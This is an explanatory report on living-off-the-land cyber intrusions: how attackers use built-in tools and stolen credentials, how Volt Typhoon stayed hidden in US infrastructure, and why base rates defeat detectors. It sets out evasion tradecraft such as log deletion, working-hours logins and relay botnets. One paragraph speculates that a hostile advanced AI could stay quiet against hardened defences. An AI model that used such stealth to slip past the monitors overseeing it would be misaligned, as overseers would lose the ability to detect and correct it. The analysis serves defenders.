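# Living-off-the-land intrusions and whether hardening pushes attackers toward stealth

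## What is a living-off-the-land intrusion?

A living-off-the-land intrusion is a break-in to a computer network in which the attacker works mainly with tools already present on the victim's systems. Office computers and servers come with programs that run commands on remote machines, copy files, schedule jobs and create user accounts, because administrators routinely do these things. An intruder with a valid account, meaning a real user's or administrator's stolen login, can use the same programs, and the activity looks much like maintenance. Security practitioners call an abused program of this sort a LOLBin, short for "living-off-the-land binary". A plainer term is "built-in tool", meaning a legitimate administrative program that shipped with the system or that the organisation installed on it.

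The main official guide for defenders comes from CISA (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and nine other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. They say attackers like the method because the tools are already trusted, so using them is less likely to set off an alarm, and because attackers don't have to pay to develop custom ones. The agencies had seen Chinese and Russian state hackers use it to enter critical infrastructure and stay there. Such access can be used for pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping a foothold in a system in order to disrupt it later. The best-known case is the Chinese group Volt Typhoon.

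### One intrusion, stage by stage

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two simulated intrusions by its red teams, specialists who attack an organisation with its consent to test it. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes both. The first target, Organisation A, provides government services. The red team did not live purely off the land there, and few real intruders do, but its attack illustrates the usual stages.

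The team got in through a web application that still had its default passwords. From there it sent phishing emails with an internal return address, which gave it control of four workstations. At this stage, an intruder who relies on malware leaves behind a malicious attachment, a new program on the disk, and regular connections from that program to a server the attacker controls. Logging in with a valid account leaves less evidence, in the form of a login record with a name, a time and a source address. The address may look harmless if the traffic passes through a relay network, a set of hijacked devices that hides where it comes from. Some intruders enter through an edge device, such as a router, firewall or VPN gateway between the network and the internet, which usually cannot run security software. Built-in tools are of little use until the attacker has some way in, so *Living off the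 Land*, a 2019 white paper from the security company Symantec, describes the method as mainly a tactic for use after entry.

The team next went after credentials. It exploited a default setting and a badly configured certificate service to gain higher privileges, then found passwords in readable files and cloud access keys set never to expire. Malware-based intruders often run a password-dumping program at this stage, and security products readily detect the common ones. Reading a password out of a configuration file leaves at most a record that someone opened the file. Copying a Windows network's account database with the built-in utility falls between the two in how easy it is to detect. Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that administrators make the same copy for disaster recovery. Credential theft is also the stage at which living-off-the-land intruders most often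 bring in outside tools. Symantec notes that the tools for it are typically not native to the system.

An intruder who has credentials can begin lateral movement, moving from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. Defenders call the time between entry and the first such move the breakout time. Malware that spreads leaves the same foreign file on each machine, while an administrator's remote-control program leaves logins at both ends and some evidence that it ran. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) examines PsExec, a Microsoft-signed program for running commands on other computers, and finds that it leaves lasting traces on disk and in memory. However, defenders see the pattern only when they read the machine's records, the network's records and the Windows registry together.

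Persistence means keeping access after a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up. With malware, an attacker does this by installing an implant that starts with the machine and connects back to the attacker. Without malware, Symantec observes, a new user account plus remote desktop access is often an adequate back door, and it leaves only one more account in a list of thousands. At Organisation A, the red team also gained access to the security team's email and used it to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. Nobody had, so the dwell time, the interval between entry and discovery, could have continued indefinitely.

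The red team set off alerts at Organisation A, but normal business operations had set off thousands of false ones, many with a higher severity rating. From here on, noise means the traces and alerts that an intruder's actions produce and that a defender could notice, whether or not anyone does. At the second target, a water utility, analysts caught the phishing payloads, the part of the operation most like ordinary malware, and isolated each affected workstation within 2 to 20 minutes. The exercise continued only because staff who knew about it ran a payload for the red team on a chosen machine. From there, the team found many of the same weaknesses.

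The last stage is the effect, which may be stolen documents, encrypted files or physical disruption. Attackers usually cause disruption through operational technology (OT), the computers that control pumps, breakers and valves. CISA's team stopped short of that. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) conclude that Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russia, probably used living-off-the-land techniques inside the control system to trip a substation's circuit breakers, causing an unplanned outage. SecurityWeek notes that Russia had used purpose-built malware, Industroyer and Industroyer2, in earlier attacks on Ukraine's energy sector. Investigators can analyze malware of that kind, whereas a breaker command issued through the operator's own software leaves a log entry, if the control system keeps a log.

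Sandworm later acted more conspicuously, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* dates the entry to June 2022 or earlier, the outage to 10 October and an attack with data-destroying malware to 12 October. Intrusions that mix built-in tools with malware are common. In *Survivalism*, a 2021 study of nearly 32 million Windows malware samples, Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found that 9.41% on average used built-in tools, compared with 26.26% of samples from state-linked and similarly advanced groups. "Living off the land" therefore describes how much an intrusion relies on the victim's own tools.

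### How defenders look for intruders

The oldest detection method uses signatures, which are fingerprints or patterns taken from files already known to be malicious. A scanner compares each file with its list of signatures and blocks the matches. Built-in tools pass this check because they are the same files the vendor shipped, and the organisation needs them to run. They also pass checks of a different kind of signature, the digital signature a vendor adds to its programs, which shows that nobody has altered the file but not who is running it. *System Binary Proxy Execution*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques, explains that programs with trusted digital signatures can typically run on Windows systems that validate signatures, and that attackers use these programs to launch malicious content.

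Behavioural rules detect suspicious actions instead. A rule might raise an alert when an office document starts a scripting tool that then fetches something from the internet. Such rules can catch the misuse of a built-in tool, but not when administrators do the same thing so often that the rule would raise too many false alarms. Barr-Smith and colleagues tested ten popular antivirus products, all advertised as having behavioural analysis, by using six built-in Windows programs to start a remote-control connection. The products caught 4 of the 60 combinations of product and program. Nine months after the researchers had warned the vendors, the products caught 25. The rules can therefore improve a lot, although some vendors replied that several of the cases were hard to detect without flagging legitimate work.

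Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software combines such rules with other functions. It runs on endpoints such as laptops and servers, where it records activity, raises alerts and can block a program or isolate a machine. Whether EDR flags or blocks a built-in tool depends heavily on configuration. According to CISA, vendors may assume that these tools are safe, and administrators who fear that EDR will block their own work may ask for settings that allow the tools.

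Defenders can detect intrusions by comparing activity with a baseline, a record of which accounts normally use which tools, on which machines, and at what hours. This requires no list of bad files or bad actions. If a payroll clerk's account starts querying servers it has never touched, the activity stands out even though every program involved is genuine and trusted. Activity gets past this check if it resembles the real account holder's habits or if nobody has recorded what is normal.

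Judging by context is hard because these tools run so often. In September 2019 Symantec blocked more than 480,000 malicious commands in PowerShell, the main Windows scripting tool for administrators. That was 0.8% of all the PowerShell activity it monitored, which implies about 60 million runs in a month. A single command is often not enough to show intent. Listing the programs open on a machine, for example, can be innocent or hostile depending on what the person does next. Shoeb and colleagues likewise describe sequences of commands that are each harmless alone but together amount to reconnaissance followed by password theft.

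### Cases at the boundary

Specialists have never fully agreed on what counts as living off the land. Barr-Smith and colleagues include any program with a recognised legitimate use that an attacker uses maliciously, either directly or as one step in a chain, but others define it more narrowly.

People most often confuse living off the land with fileless malware, which is malicious code that avoids leaving an ordinary program file on the disk. Some fileless malware lives only in memory and, as Government Technology explains, vanishes when the machine restarts. Other kinds hide a script in the Windows settings database so that the attack begins again after a restart. Symantec's *Living off the land and fileless attack techniques*, published in 2017, treated both kinds as categories of living off the land, alongside the abuse of dual-use tools. Barr-Smith and colleagues left out the injection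 of code into running programs, a common fileless technique, because it does not depend on a legitimate tool. Their narrower usage is more helpful here because fileless malware is still foreign code, which a product that inspects memory could detect.

Abusing legitimate remote-access products comes closer to living off the land. Companies buy this software to manage, patch and support their computers from afar, and it can run commands on every machine in the network, including the most sensitive. If the organisation already has the product, abusing it is living off the land in the full sense. *Behind the Power Outage* (Symantec, November 2026) describes an intruder who did this with a program for managing backup power supplies, which provided a trusted way to run code on the server that held the network's accounts. The intruder then launched an implant, so this case also mixed living off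 the land with malware.

Other intruders bring legitimate tools with them. Hexacorn's *Bring your own lolbas?* proposed the label "bring your own" for signed programs that can do a built-in tool's work but are not necessarily on the victim's machine. The FBI's October 2026 advisory, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*, describes a recent case in which hackers kept their access with VPN software. Such a tool passes signature checks, but a defender who knows what belongs on each machine can spot its arrival.

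An attacker may also run the tool on a machine they control. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a group linked to Iran that tampered with internet-exposed controllers at water utilities. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of that research, the group installed commercial engineering software on rented servers and probably connected from there, so its traffic could pass for authorised engineering work.

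### How the term and the catalogues arose

The practice is much older than its name. Symantec says it has been used for decades, especially on Unix systems. According to Armor, Christopher Campbell and Matt Graeber introduced the phrase "living off the land" in 2013 at the security conference DerbyCon. The term "LOLBin" came later, from a Twitter discussion. LOLBAS's *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)* says that Philip Goh suggested the term and that an online poll approved it with 69% of the vote.

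LOLBAS is a volunteer project to document every Windows program, script and library that attackers can abuse in this way. Shoeb and colleagues count more than 347 programs in it. Similar catalogues cover Unix, macOS and Windows drivers, and defenders use them to decide which programs to restrict or watch. Vendors keep shipping new features that attackers can abuse. For example, *Living off the Local Model* (2026) examines the abuse of language models that now come inside web browsers, often without the user's knowledge.

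The catalogues leave out ordinary uses of tools. To qualify for LOLBAS, a program must be signed by Microsoft and, with some exceptions, have "unexpected" functions, because the project does not document intended uses. An intruder who logs in through remote desktop and opens files is using everything as intended, so a list of suspicious tools helps least with the intrusions that look most ordinary.

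### Hardening and the two claims

Hardening is any change that serves at least one of three separate aims: making a system harder to enter, making it harder to move through, or monitoring it better.

- Blocking entry covers repairs to known flaws, the removal of default passwords, and logins that require more than a password.
- Restricting movement covers division of the network into segments, limits on what each account may do, and allowlisting, under which only approved programs run.
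- Improving detection covers detailed logs stored where an intruder cannot alter them, baselines, and alerts tuned so that analysts can keep up with them.

CISA recommends all of these together. Some measures serve two aims: allowlisting, for example, can block a program and also produce an alert.

There are two opposed claims about how intruders respond to hardening. One is that they become noisier, because an intruder who finds the easy route closed has to try others, and each failed attempt is another chance for someone to notice. This is part of the appeal of defence in depth, the use of several overlapping layers of protection, which CISA has urged after its own simulated break-ins. The claim assumes that somebody sees the extra noise and acts on it, which was true at the water utility but not at Organisation A.

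The opposite claim is that hardening makes the remaining intruders quieter. One reason is selection, since defenders catch the clumsy intruders and leave the careful ones, even if no attacker learns anything. Another is learning, as attackers study what gives them away and stop doing it. It can also involve displacement, a shift to another method, target or place after defenders protect one. Symantec wrote in 2017 that attackers were reverting to simple methods because exploitable unknown flaws had become harder to find. CrowdStrike's *Staying Off the Land* argued that once EDR products began to watch for abused built-in tools, an attacker could lower the risk of detection by doing as much as possible away from the monitored machine. Both companies sell detection products, and neither statement is a measurement.

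The answer also matters because some people hope that a hostile advanced AI would have to make many attempts against well-hardened infrastructure, and that its failures would expose it early. If hardening mostly favors attackers who use quiet methods and leads others to learn them, a lack of alarms would be much weaker evidence of safety. Attackers already use AI agents to run intrusions, at what Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls machine speed.

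## What did Volt Typhoon do inside American infrastructure networks?

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) say works for the Chinese state. Other security companies call it BRONZE SILHOUETTE or VANGUARD PANDA, and one tracks an overlapping group as VOLTZITE. Microsoft and the five countries' cyber agencies publicly identified the group on 24 May 2023.

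Microsoft (2023) dated the activity to mid-2021. The victims were in Guam, a Pacific territory with an important American naval base, and elsewhere in the United States, across nine sectors including communications, utilities, transportation, government and education. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The agencies' companion advisory, CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023, AA23-144A), was mainly a guide to finding the group's traces. Rob Joyce, then cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a statement to Breaking Defense that China's goal was to be able to disrupt critical infrastructure in a future conflict (*Chinese ‘Volt Typhoon’ hack underlines shift in Beijing’s targets, skills*, 2023).

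In February 2024 the American agencies and their partners published a much fuller advisory, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (AA24-038A), which drew on the agencies' own work at victims' sites. The agencies confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transportation and water. In some of these networks they saw signs that the hackers had kept access for at least five years. They now had high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself in office networks to reach operational technology.

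The agencies inferred that purpose from the hackers' choice of targets and behaviour, which did not fit ordinary spying. Tim Haugh, who led the NSA and US Cyber Command from 2024 until his dismissal in April 2025, made the same argument about a small-town utility in CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. He said that the utility offered no economic advantage or foreign intelligence, so access was useful only in a crisis or a war. RUSI's *Typhoons in Cyberspace* points out that China had no history of disruptive cyber attacks to support this inference.

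*Chinese Cyberespionage Group BRONZE SILHOUETTE Targets U.S. Government and Defense Organizations*, a 2023 report by the security company Secureworks, had instead concluded that the group was gathering intelligence. Secureworks had worked with a different set of victims, and the group may well have had more than one purpose.

China denies responsibility. A January 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman accusing the United States of spreading disinformation about Chinese hackers. It also reports that when the US Secretary of State raised the allegations with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, Wang called them a phantom meant to increase support for military spending. The Journal later reported, citing two unnamed people, that Chinese representatives had acknowledged responsibility at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The security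 writer Bruce Schneier described this more cautiously in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*.

### Eight steps toward the control systems

The hackers adapted their methods to each victim, but the agencies found that they typically followed the same course. By purpose, the steps in the 2024 advisory are:

1. **Study the target.** Before breaking in, the hackers learned how the network was laid out, what security it had, how its users normally behaved and who ran it.
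2. **Get in.** They exploited flaws in edge devices, some publicly known and some not, and then connected through the victim's VPN as a remote employee would.
3. **Become an administrator.** They exploited further flaws to raise their privileges, or found a password that someone had stored carelessly on the edge device.
4. **Reach the domain controller**, the server that holds a Windows network's accounts. They usually logged in by remote desktop with a valid administrator account.
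5. **Learn the network from inside.** They used built-in tools to search the login records, concentrating on particular people and periods.
6. **Copy the account database**, which holds every username along with a scrambled form of each password.
7. **Recover the passwords**, probably on their own machines.
8. **Move toward the OT.** They explored further with the stronger accounts and tried the default passwords of equipment vendors.

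Victims are unlikely to notice several of these steps. The attackers do their preliminary study and password cracking mostly outside the victim's network, and they enter through an edge device that EDR doesn't cover. Victims have the best chance of detecting the sixth step, copying the account database, because it leaves entries in a Windows application log that tend to outlast the security log. CISA tells defenders to check those entries.

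The agencies describe one victim in the water sector, where the hackers connected through the VPN with an administrator's credentials and, over nine months, moved to a file server, a domain controller and two management servers. One management server was adjacent to operational technology. On it, the hackers looked through a remote-access program's saved connections, which included water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies concluded that the group potentially had access to those systems but did not report that it had opened any of them. At another organisation, the hackers did reach a control system and could have moved to a second.

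### Habits that kept the group quiet

The group stayed hidden partly by using built-in tools, but also through restraint and preparation. The agencies believe that studying staff and their routines early on helped the hackers avoid standing out. In some cases, they may have avoided using stolen credentials outside normal working hours, when a login might have set off an alert. They also routed their connections through hijacked home and small-office routers, many infected with malware called KV Botnet, so that much of the traffic came from internet providers in the victim's own area.

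Once they had working credentials, the hackers did little beyond looking around the network, which the agencies took as a sign that they wanted lasting access rather than an immediate result. Secureworks' responders also saw them work in short bursts. In a June 2021 case, the hackers had the account database only 90 minutes after entering the network.

They did come back, however. A stolen database slowly loses its value as passwords change and employees leave. At one organisation the group probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it made two copies within nine months. The Journal's reporters describe a regional airport where the hackers returned every six months to check that they could still get in. Each visit was brief, but returning for fresh credentials meant repeating the step most likely to leave a record.

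The hackers also deleted selected logs. At a CrowdStrike customer, one day's web server log had no entries for the first 12 hours. Deleting logs can reveal an intruder, because Windows creates a new record when its security log is cleared. CISA's 2023 advisory recommends investigating every such record, since administrators seldom have reason to clear that log. Any copies of the deleted logs on a separate server would also survive.

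The hackers still left some traces at most stages, but many victims weren't looking for them. Microsoft saw the hackers adjust and repeat commands as if they were experimenting. In one case from the 2024 advisory, a failed attempt to copy an administrator's browser history over the network left an error in an event log.

### The tools it brought along

Microsoft said that Volt Typhoon relied "almost exclusively" on living off the land and rarely used malware after entry. People often go further and say that the group uses nothing except what it finds on the victim's machines. Official language encouraged this. When the NSA announced the 2023 advisory, Joyce described an actor "using built-in network tools to evade our defenses and leaving no trace behind", as Intelligence Community News' *China state-sponsored cyber actor using built-in network tools to target CI sector* records.

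Both advisories list tools that the hackers brought in. The 2023 advisory names Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows; Impacket, a toolkit that can run commands on other machines and steal credentials; and a customised version of Fast Reverse Proxy, which opens a hidden channel out of the network. It also describes web shells, small scripts planted on a web server so that an attacker can send it commands. The 2024 advisory adds a free forensic tool for capturing a computer's memory, a network scanner and an outdated copy of a genuine Windows component. The hackers packed the scanner and the proxy program to disguise them, and gave the proxy files names that resembled ordinary services.

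The sources differ on how often this happened. Microsoft saw the customised versions of Impacket and the proxy program only in rare cases, while the Five Eyes agencies wrote that the group regularly used one of Impacket's functions. Secureworks reported that the group favoured web shells for keeping access, and its responders found one in each of the three intrusions they described from 2021 and 2022. The 2024 advisory says that the group kept access mainly through valid accounts. Secureworks' account centres on government and defence organisations, while the agencies were describing infrastructure operators. The periods also overlap, because the agencies' evidence reaches back at least five years. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the hackers became quieter over time.

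CrowdStrike's *Business as Usual* describes the most elaborate tool the hackers brought in. They had replaced a component of a customer's web server with a version containing a backdoor, and had changed the file's date so that it looked untouched. CrowdStrike thought, with moderate confidence, that the group reserved this backdoor for its more valuable targets. The hackers could evidently build custom malware, but they mostly did without it once they had entered a network. The tools they brought in were mostly for stealing credentials and keeping a channel open.

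### The utility in Littleton, Massachusetts

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility, serves two towns about 30 miles northwest of Boston. It generates no electricity and is not part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions. On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, its general manager, Nick Lawler, took a call from a man who said he was from the FBI. The caller said the utility was one of about 200 critical infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had compromised. He then asked Lawler to click a link sent to Lawler's personal email address.

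Lawler told the American Public Power Association that he thought the call was a scam. He phoned the FBI's local field office himself and still had doubts until federal agents arrived on the Monday. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* gives a slightly different version, in which his assistant general manager, David Ketchen, took the call.

Investigators traced the intrusion back to February 2023, which means the hackers were inside the network for roughly 300 days. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* makes the target sound bigger than it was. The hackers came in through a firewall. Lawler told Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities* that the firewall had a zero-day vulnerability, meaning a flaw unknown to the vendor, but he told the power association that an outside security provider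 had not finished installing a patch. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article on the case, says the flaw was a year old. If a patch was available, routine maintenance might have kept the intruders out.

Once inside, the attackers stole logins and posed as an employee. CBS News reports that they installed no malware. Dragos, an industrial security company that Littleton hired, found them moving between machines through file sharing and remote desktop, close to the operational technology (OT). According to a Dragos expert quoted in The Record, they wanted operating procedures for the control systems and data on the grid's physical layout, which an attacker would need in order to know where to strike. Dragos found that the stolen information included no sensitive customer data.

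It is less clear why they got no further. CBS News says that the investigators caught them before they had operational control. The trade-press article credits the division of the network into segments, which supposedly kept them out of the OT. But Lawler describes a flat network in which anyone with administrator credentials could reach everything, and Dragos lists the mixing of office and OT traffic among the utility's problems. Lawler ran the utility and Dragos examined its network, so their accounts are better evidence. They imply that the intruders' choice or lack of time mattered more than any barrier.

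Littleton learned of the intrusion from the FBI. A month or two before the FBI called, the utility had begun installing Dragos sensors on its OT through a government-funded programme. Nothing in Lawler's or Dragos's account suggests that the sensors raised the alarm, though the installation was incomplete and they had had little time to do so. After the call, the sensors quickly confirmed the intrusion and showed where the hackers were going, and Lawler says that this was when it became real for the utility. Neither he nor Dragos explains how the FBI knew. Dragos wrote its case study to promote the product it describes.

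With Lawler's permission, federal investigators then watched the hackers for about another month while the network stayed exposed. The utility then rebuilt the network from scratch with CISA's help and separated its main parts.

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, had told reporters that the group chose very strategic targets. "It's not a spray and pray," he said (Fortune, 2024). Haugh concluded nearly the opposite from Littleton, reasoning that if China would go after a provider that small, it would consider any target. The 2024 advisory partly reconciles these views by noting that some of the small victims provided critical services to larger organisations or key locations. Littleton doesn't obviously fit that description, and Haugh himself suggested that trouble in many ordinary towns would keep American attention at home during a crisis in the Pacific.

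### What gave the group away

The trail began at the Port of Houston, where hackers entered a server that employees used to reset their passwords on 19 August 2021. According to a Coast Guard analysis described by Lyngaas in *Hackers breached computer network at key US port*, the intruders exploited an unknown flaw and planted malicious code. About 90 minutes later they began to steal login credentials, and within minutes the port's security staff had cut the server off. Nobody had publicly attributed the attack at that point.

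The port had only recently moved on from basic antivirus software and a single employee working part-time on security, according to the Journal. Its improved defences were still modest, but they caught the intrusion at the point where it was easiest to detect. The Coast Guard concluded that if the port had not caught the hackers, the stolen logins would have given them unrestricted remote access to the IT network.

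The port's report helped expose the other intrusions. Tom Burt, who oversaw threat intelligence at Microsoft, said in an interview relayed by OODA Loop (2023) that his analysts found the group while investigating an intrusion at an American port, presumably Houston. They traced the same hackers to other companies and to a communications provider in Guam. Burt told the Journal that the similar methods and pattern of victims showed his analysts that this was a new group. They could compare the intrusions because security features in Windows, Office and Microsoft's cloud send the company billions of signals, far more than any one victim could see. FBI agents then visited more than a dozen sites in 2022 and 2023, where some of the victims didn't know that anyone had broken in.

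CrowdStrike's customer discovered the group after installing CrowdStrike's EDR on a server where the hackers had planted a web shell almost six months earlier. The first time the hackers became active after the installation, the EDR raised an alert because a web server program was rapidly running commands to explore the network, which web servers do not normally do. CrowdStrike then isolated the machine.

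The investigators then found the intruders' earlier work in files the hackers had missed. The hackers had deleted their scripts and cleaned the logs, but the web server had automatically saved a translated copy of each script in another folder. Thomas Etheridge of CrowdStrike told The CyberWire's *Creating PANDA-monium* (2023) that new EDR installations uncover existing intruders "quite frequently". His company sells such installations, but the timeline in this case supports his claim.

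| Victim | First warning | Time the intruder had already had |
|---|---|---|
| Port of Houston | Staff noticed the credential theft | About 90 minutes |
| CrowdStrike customer | New EDR flagged exploratory commands | Almost 6 months |
| Littleton | Call from the FBI | About 9 months |

Someone discovered these cases and chose to publicise them, so they cannot give a typical dwell time. They do show that the hackers' activity was noticeable enough for a defender to catch them, at least where someone was watching the right machine.

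### Why work this way?

The 2023 advisory explains the use of built-in tools as evasion, because they avoid EDR alerts and leave little in the logs that Windows keeps by default. This convincingly describes the benefits, but the victims' weak security makes it less convincing as an account of what drove the group. The 2024 advisory says that some victims were small organisations with limited cybersecurity, and federal agents found mediocre security at the sites they visited. Littleton had an unpatched firewall and a flat network. Because these sites lacked strong defences, such defences cannot explain the group's stealth.

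Defences elsewhere might explain why Volt Typhoon was careful even in weakly defended networks. Secureworks had seen the group in government and defence networks since 2021, and hackers who learn careful habits against difficult targets may keep them at easy ones. Also, if a small utility runs Microsoft's security products, an unfamiliar file there may reach analysts who are comparing it with files from hundreds of other networks. Microsoft's 2023 disclosure included digital fingerprints for 19 of the group's custom proxy files, which allowed defenders anywhere to search for them. An intruder running many operations at once therefore has reason to avoid malware even where the local defender would never notice it. This explanation fits the way Microsoft connected the victims, but no public evidence shows that the hackers reasoned like this.

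The hackers may also have used built-in tools to save the cost of custom ones. Joyce called built-in tools easier as well as more effective, and Microsoft similarly noted that hijacking routers spared the group the expense of renting its own infrastructure. But the group was not short of money. It could discover and exploit unknown flaws, it wrote a custom backdoor, and for years it kept returning to the same networks with people typing commands by hand. Saving money may help explain the choice of tools, but not why the hackers would keep to a victim's office hours or clean up logs.

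Secureworks proposed that the group was trying to avoid public exposure. Its researchers had seen several Chinese groups grow more careful, particularly against Western targets. They thought the likely causes were US indictments of Chinese nationals, public reports by security companies, and pressure from Chinese leaders who wanted less scrutiny. Officials once thought of Chinese hackers as noisy, drunken burglars, according to the Journal. The wish to avoid exposure accounts well for the relay routers and deleted logs, which hide the intruder's identity as well as its actions. It also explains stealth against poorly defended victims, since evidence found on any network can lead to an indictment. But the explanation rests on timing, and Secureworks offered no direct evidence of what Beijing had told its hackers.

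The exposure theory bears on whether hardening makes attackers quieter, but the defence it points to is public exposure. Indictments and public reports make discovery more damaging for attackers without making networks harder to enter, and they depend on somebody detecting an intrusion and publishing the findings. If Secureworks is right, the group learned stealth from the consequences of detection, possibly ones that other hackers faced, rather than from obstacles in the networks it entered.

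Volt Typhoon's mission would also have required stealth. A thief who is discovered after taking documents still has them, but access meant for a future war is useless if the victim finds it beforehand, and nobody knows when the war will come. The group would therefore have had reason to stay quiet in any network whose defenders might someday look. If the agencies are right about pre-positioning, this motive explains the long inactivity after the credential theft better than the others do. The argument is partly circular, because that inactivity is part of the agencies' evidence for pre-positioning, but the collection of OT diagrams and the choice of targets give pre-positioning some independent support.

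In late 2022 and early 2023, George Barnes, then deputy director of the NSA, wondered whether Beijing wanted the Americans to find the hackers and be frightened out of defending Taiwan. The effort the hackers put into hiding is evidence against this, because the intrusions could deter the Americans only once they were discovered, and some of the footholds had lasted for years.

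## Why is an intruder with valid credentials hard to detect?

A defender has to know what a password's owner normally does, and have time to investigate unusual activity, to tell the owner from an intruder who stole the password. The 2024 guide by CISA and its partner agencies, which draws on real incidents and tests by the agencies' own red teams, explains why many organisations can't do this.

### What the agencies found

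In many of the tests, the organisation had no baseline, and its automated systems made an intruder even harder to spot. Vulnerability scanners and maintenance programs routinely carry out highly privileged actions, many of which look suspicious. Unless someone has marked these actions as expected, they make everything else in the log hard to find.

Many defenders also relied on EDR without tuning it to their network. The red teams often found built-in tools open to every user, including staff who didn't need them. They also found broad exceptions for PsExec, a remote-command program, that were made for administrators who used it regularly but also covered intruders.

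Defenders often keep the default logging settings, which omit much of the detail needed to tell an intruder from an administrator. Routers and older systems seldom offer detailed logs. Some vendors charge extra for detailed logs, and the agencies warn that certain intrusions show up only there.

The people who could explain an odd event often work in another department. IT staff may know that last night's burst of remote commands was a software upgrade, but the security team may have no easy way to ask them. The agencies say an investigation in a large organisation can take several months, while the intruder keeps expanding their access.

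Finally, these intrusions leave few indicators of compromise, which are specific details that one victim can pass on to others, such as a file's fingerprint or a server's address. Microsoft could publish fingerprints of Volt Typhoon's proxy files, but a stolen login has no comparable detail to publish. Attackers can also easily change file names and server addresses, so even the few indicators that exist may soon be useless.

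Most of these failings come from neglect or lack of money, and an organisation can correct them. But the agencies say that even organisations that follow best practice find the technique hard to spot, and that there is "no foolproof solution" for fully preventing or detecting it. They add that defenders rarely detect CISA's red teams, which often use the same techniques.

### Why rare events swamp a good detector

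Part of the difficulty would remain even in a well-run network, because malicious events are so rare. Suppose a network produces 10 million administrative events a day, such as logins, remote commands and account changes, and an intruder causes 20 of them. If a detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, it will raise 18 true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones. An analyst who opens an alert at random has about a 1 in 560 chance of finding the intruder.

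The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent events that it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are true is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 2 in a million and *d* is 0.9. For half the alerts to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so *f* must be *dp*/(1 − *p*), or about 1.8 per million. This is more than 500 times lower than the detector's original 0.1%.

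| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 15% |
| 1.8 in a million | 18 | 50% |

Catching more of the malicious events barely helps. A detector that caught all 20 would add two true alerts to the pile of 10,000.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to computer security. He explained it with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. He then imagined a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about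 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

The 50% target is lenient. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before it is wrong half the time. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

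The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every event separately, while a defender needs to catch the intruder only once. If detections were independent, a very strict detector that caught just 10% of malicious events would still flag at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because the intruder keeps using the same account and tools, so a detector that misses the first event will probably miss many of the rest.

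Defenders can also judge accounts instead of events. If a program reviewed 5,000 accounts once a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean five false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate. But the program would have to detect an intruder's few actions within a busy administrator's day. Volt Typhoon's short, infrequent visits would give it little data.

### What commercial products catch

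In *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) ran four attack scenarios against eleven leading EDR products, which failed to prevent or log most of the attacks.

Later results are better. MITRE regularly tests vendors' security products by imitating known hacking groups on networks the products are monitoring. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022. A product may record an attack step without raising an alert. The average share of recorded steps that produced an alert rose from 69.8% in the 2020 round to 85.5% in 2022.

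Even so, Shen and colleagues concluded that the products struggled with living off the land. When the attackers collected a victim's email, the products recorded it 95.2% of the time but raised an alert in only 37.5% of the recorded cases, because ordinary users do much the same thing. The products also blocked quiet methods less often. In 2022, 21 of 22 products stopped an attack that began with a malicious Word document, but only 12 and 15 stopped two tests that imitated administrators copying system data and changing settings. MITRE had separated these actions from the rest of the attack, though, so the products lacked context they might have had in a real one.

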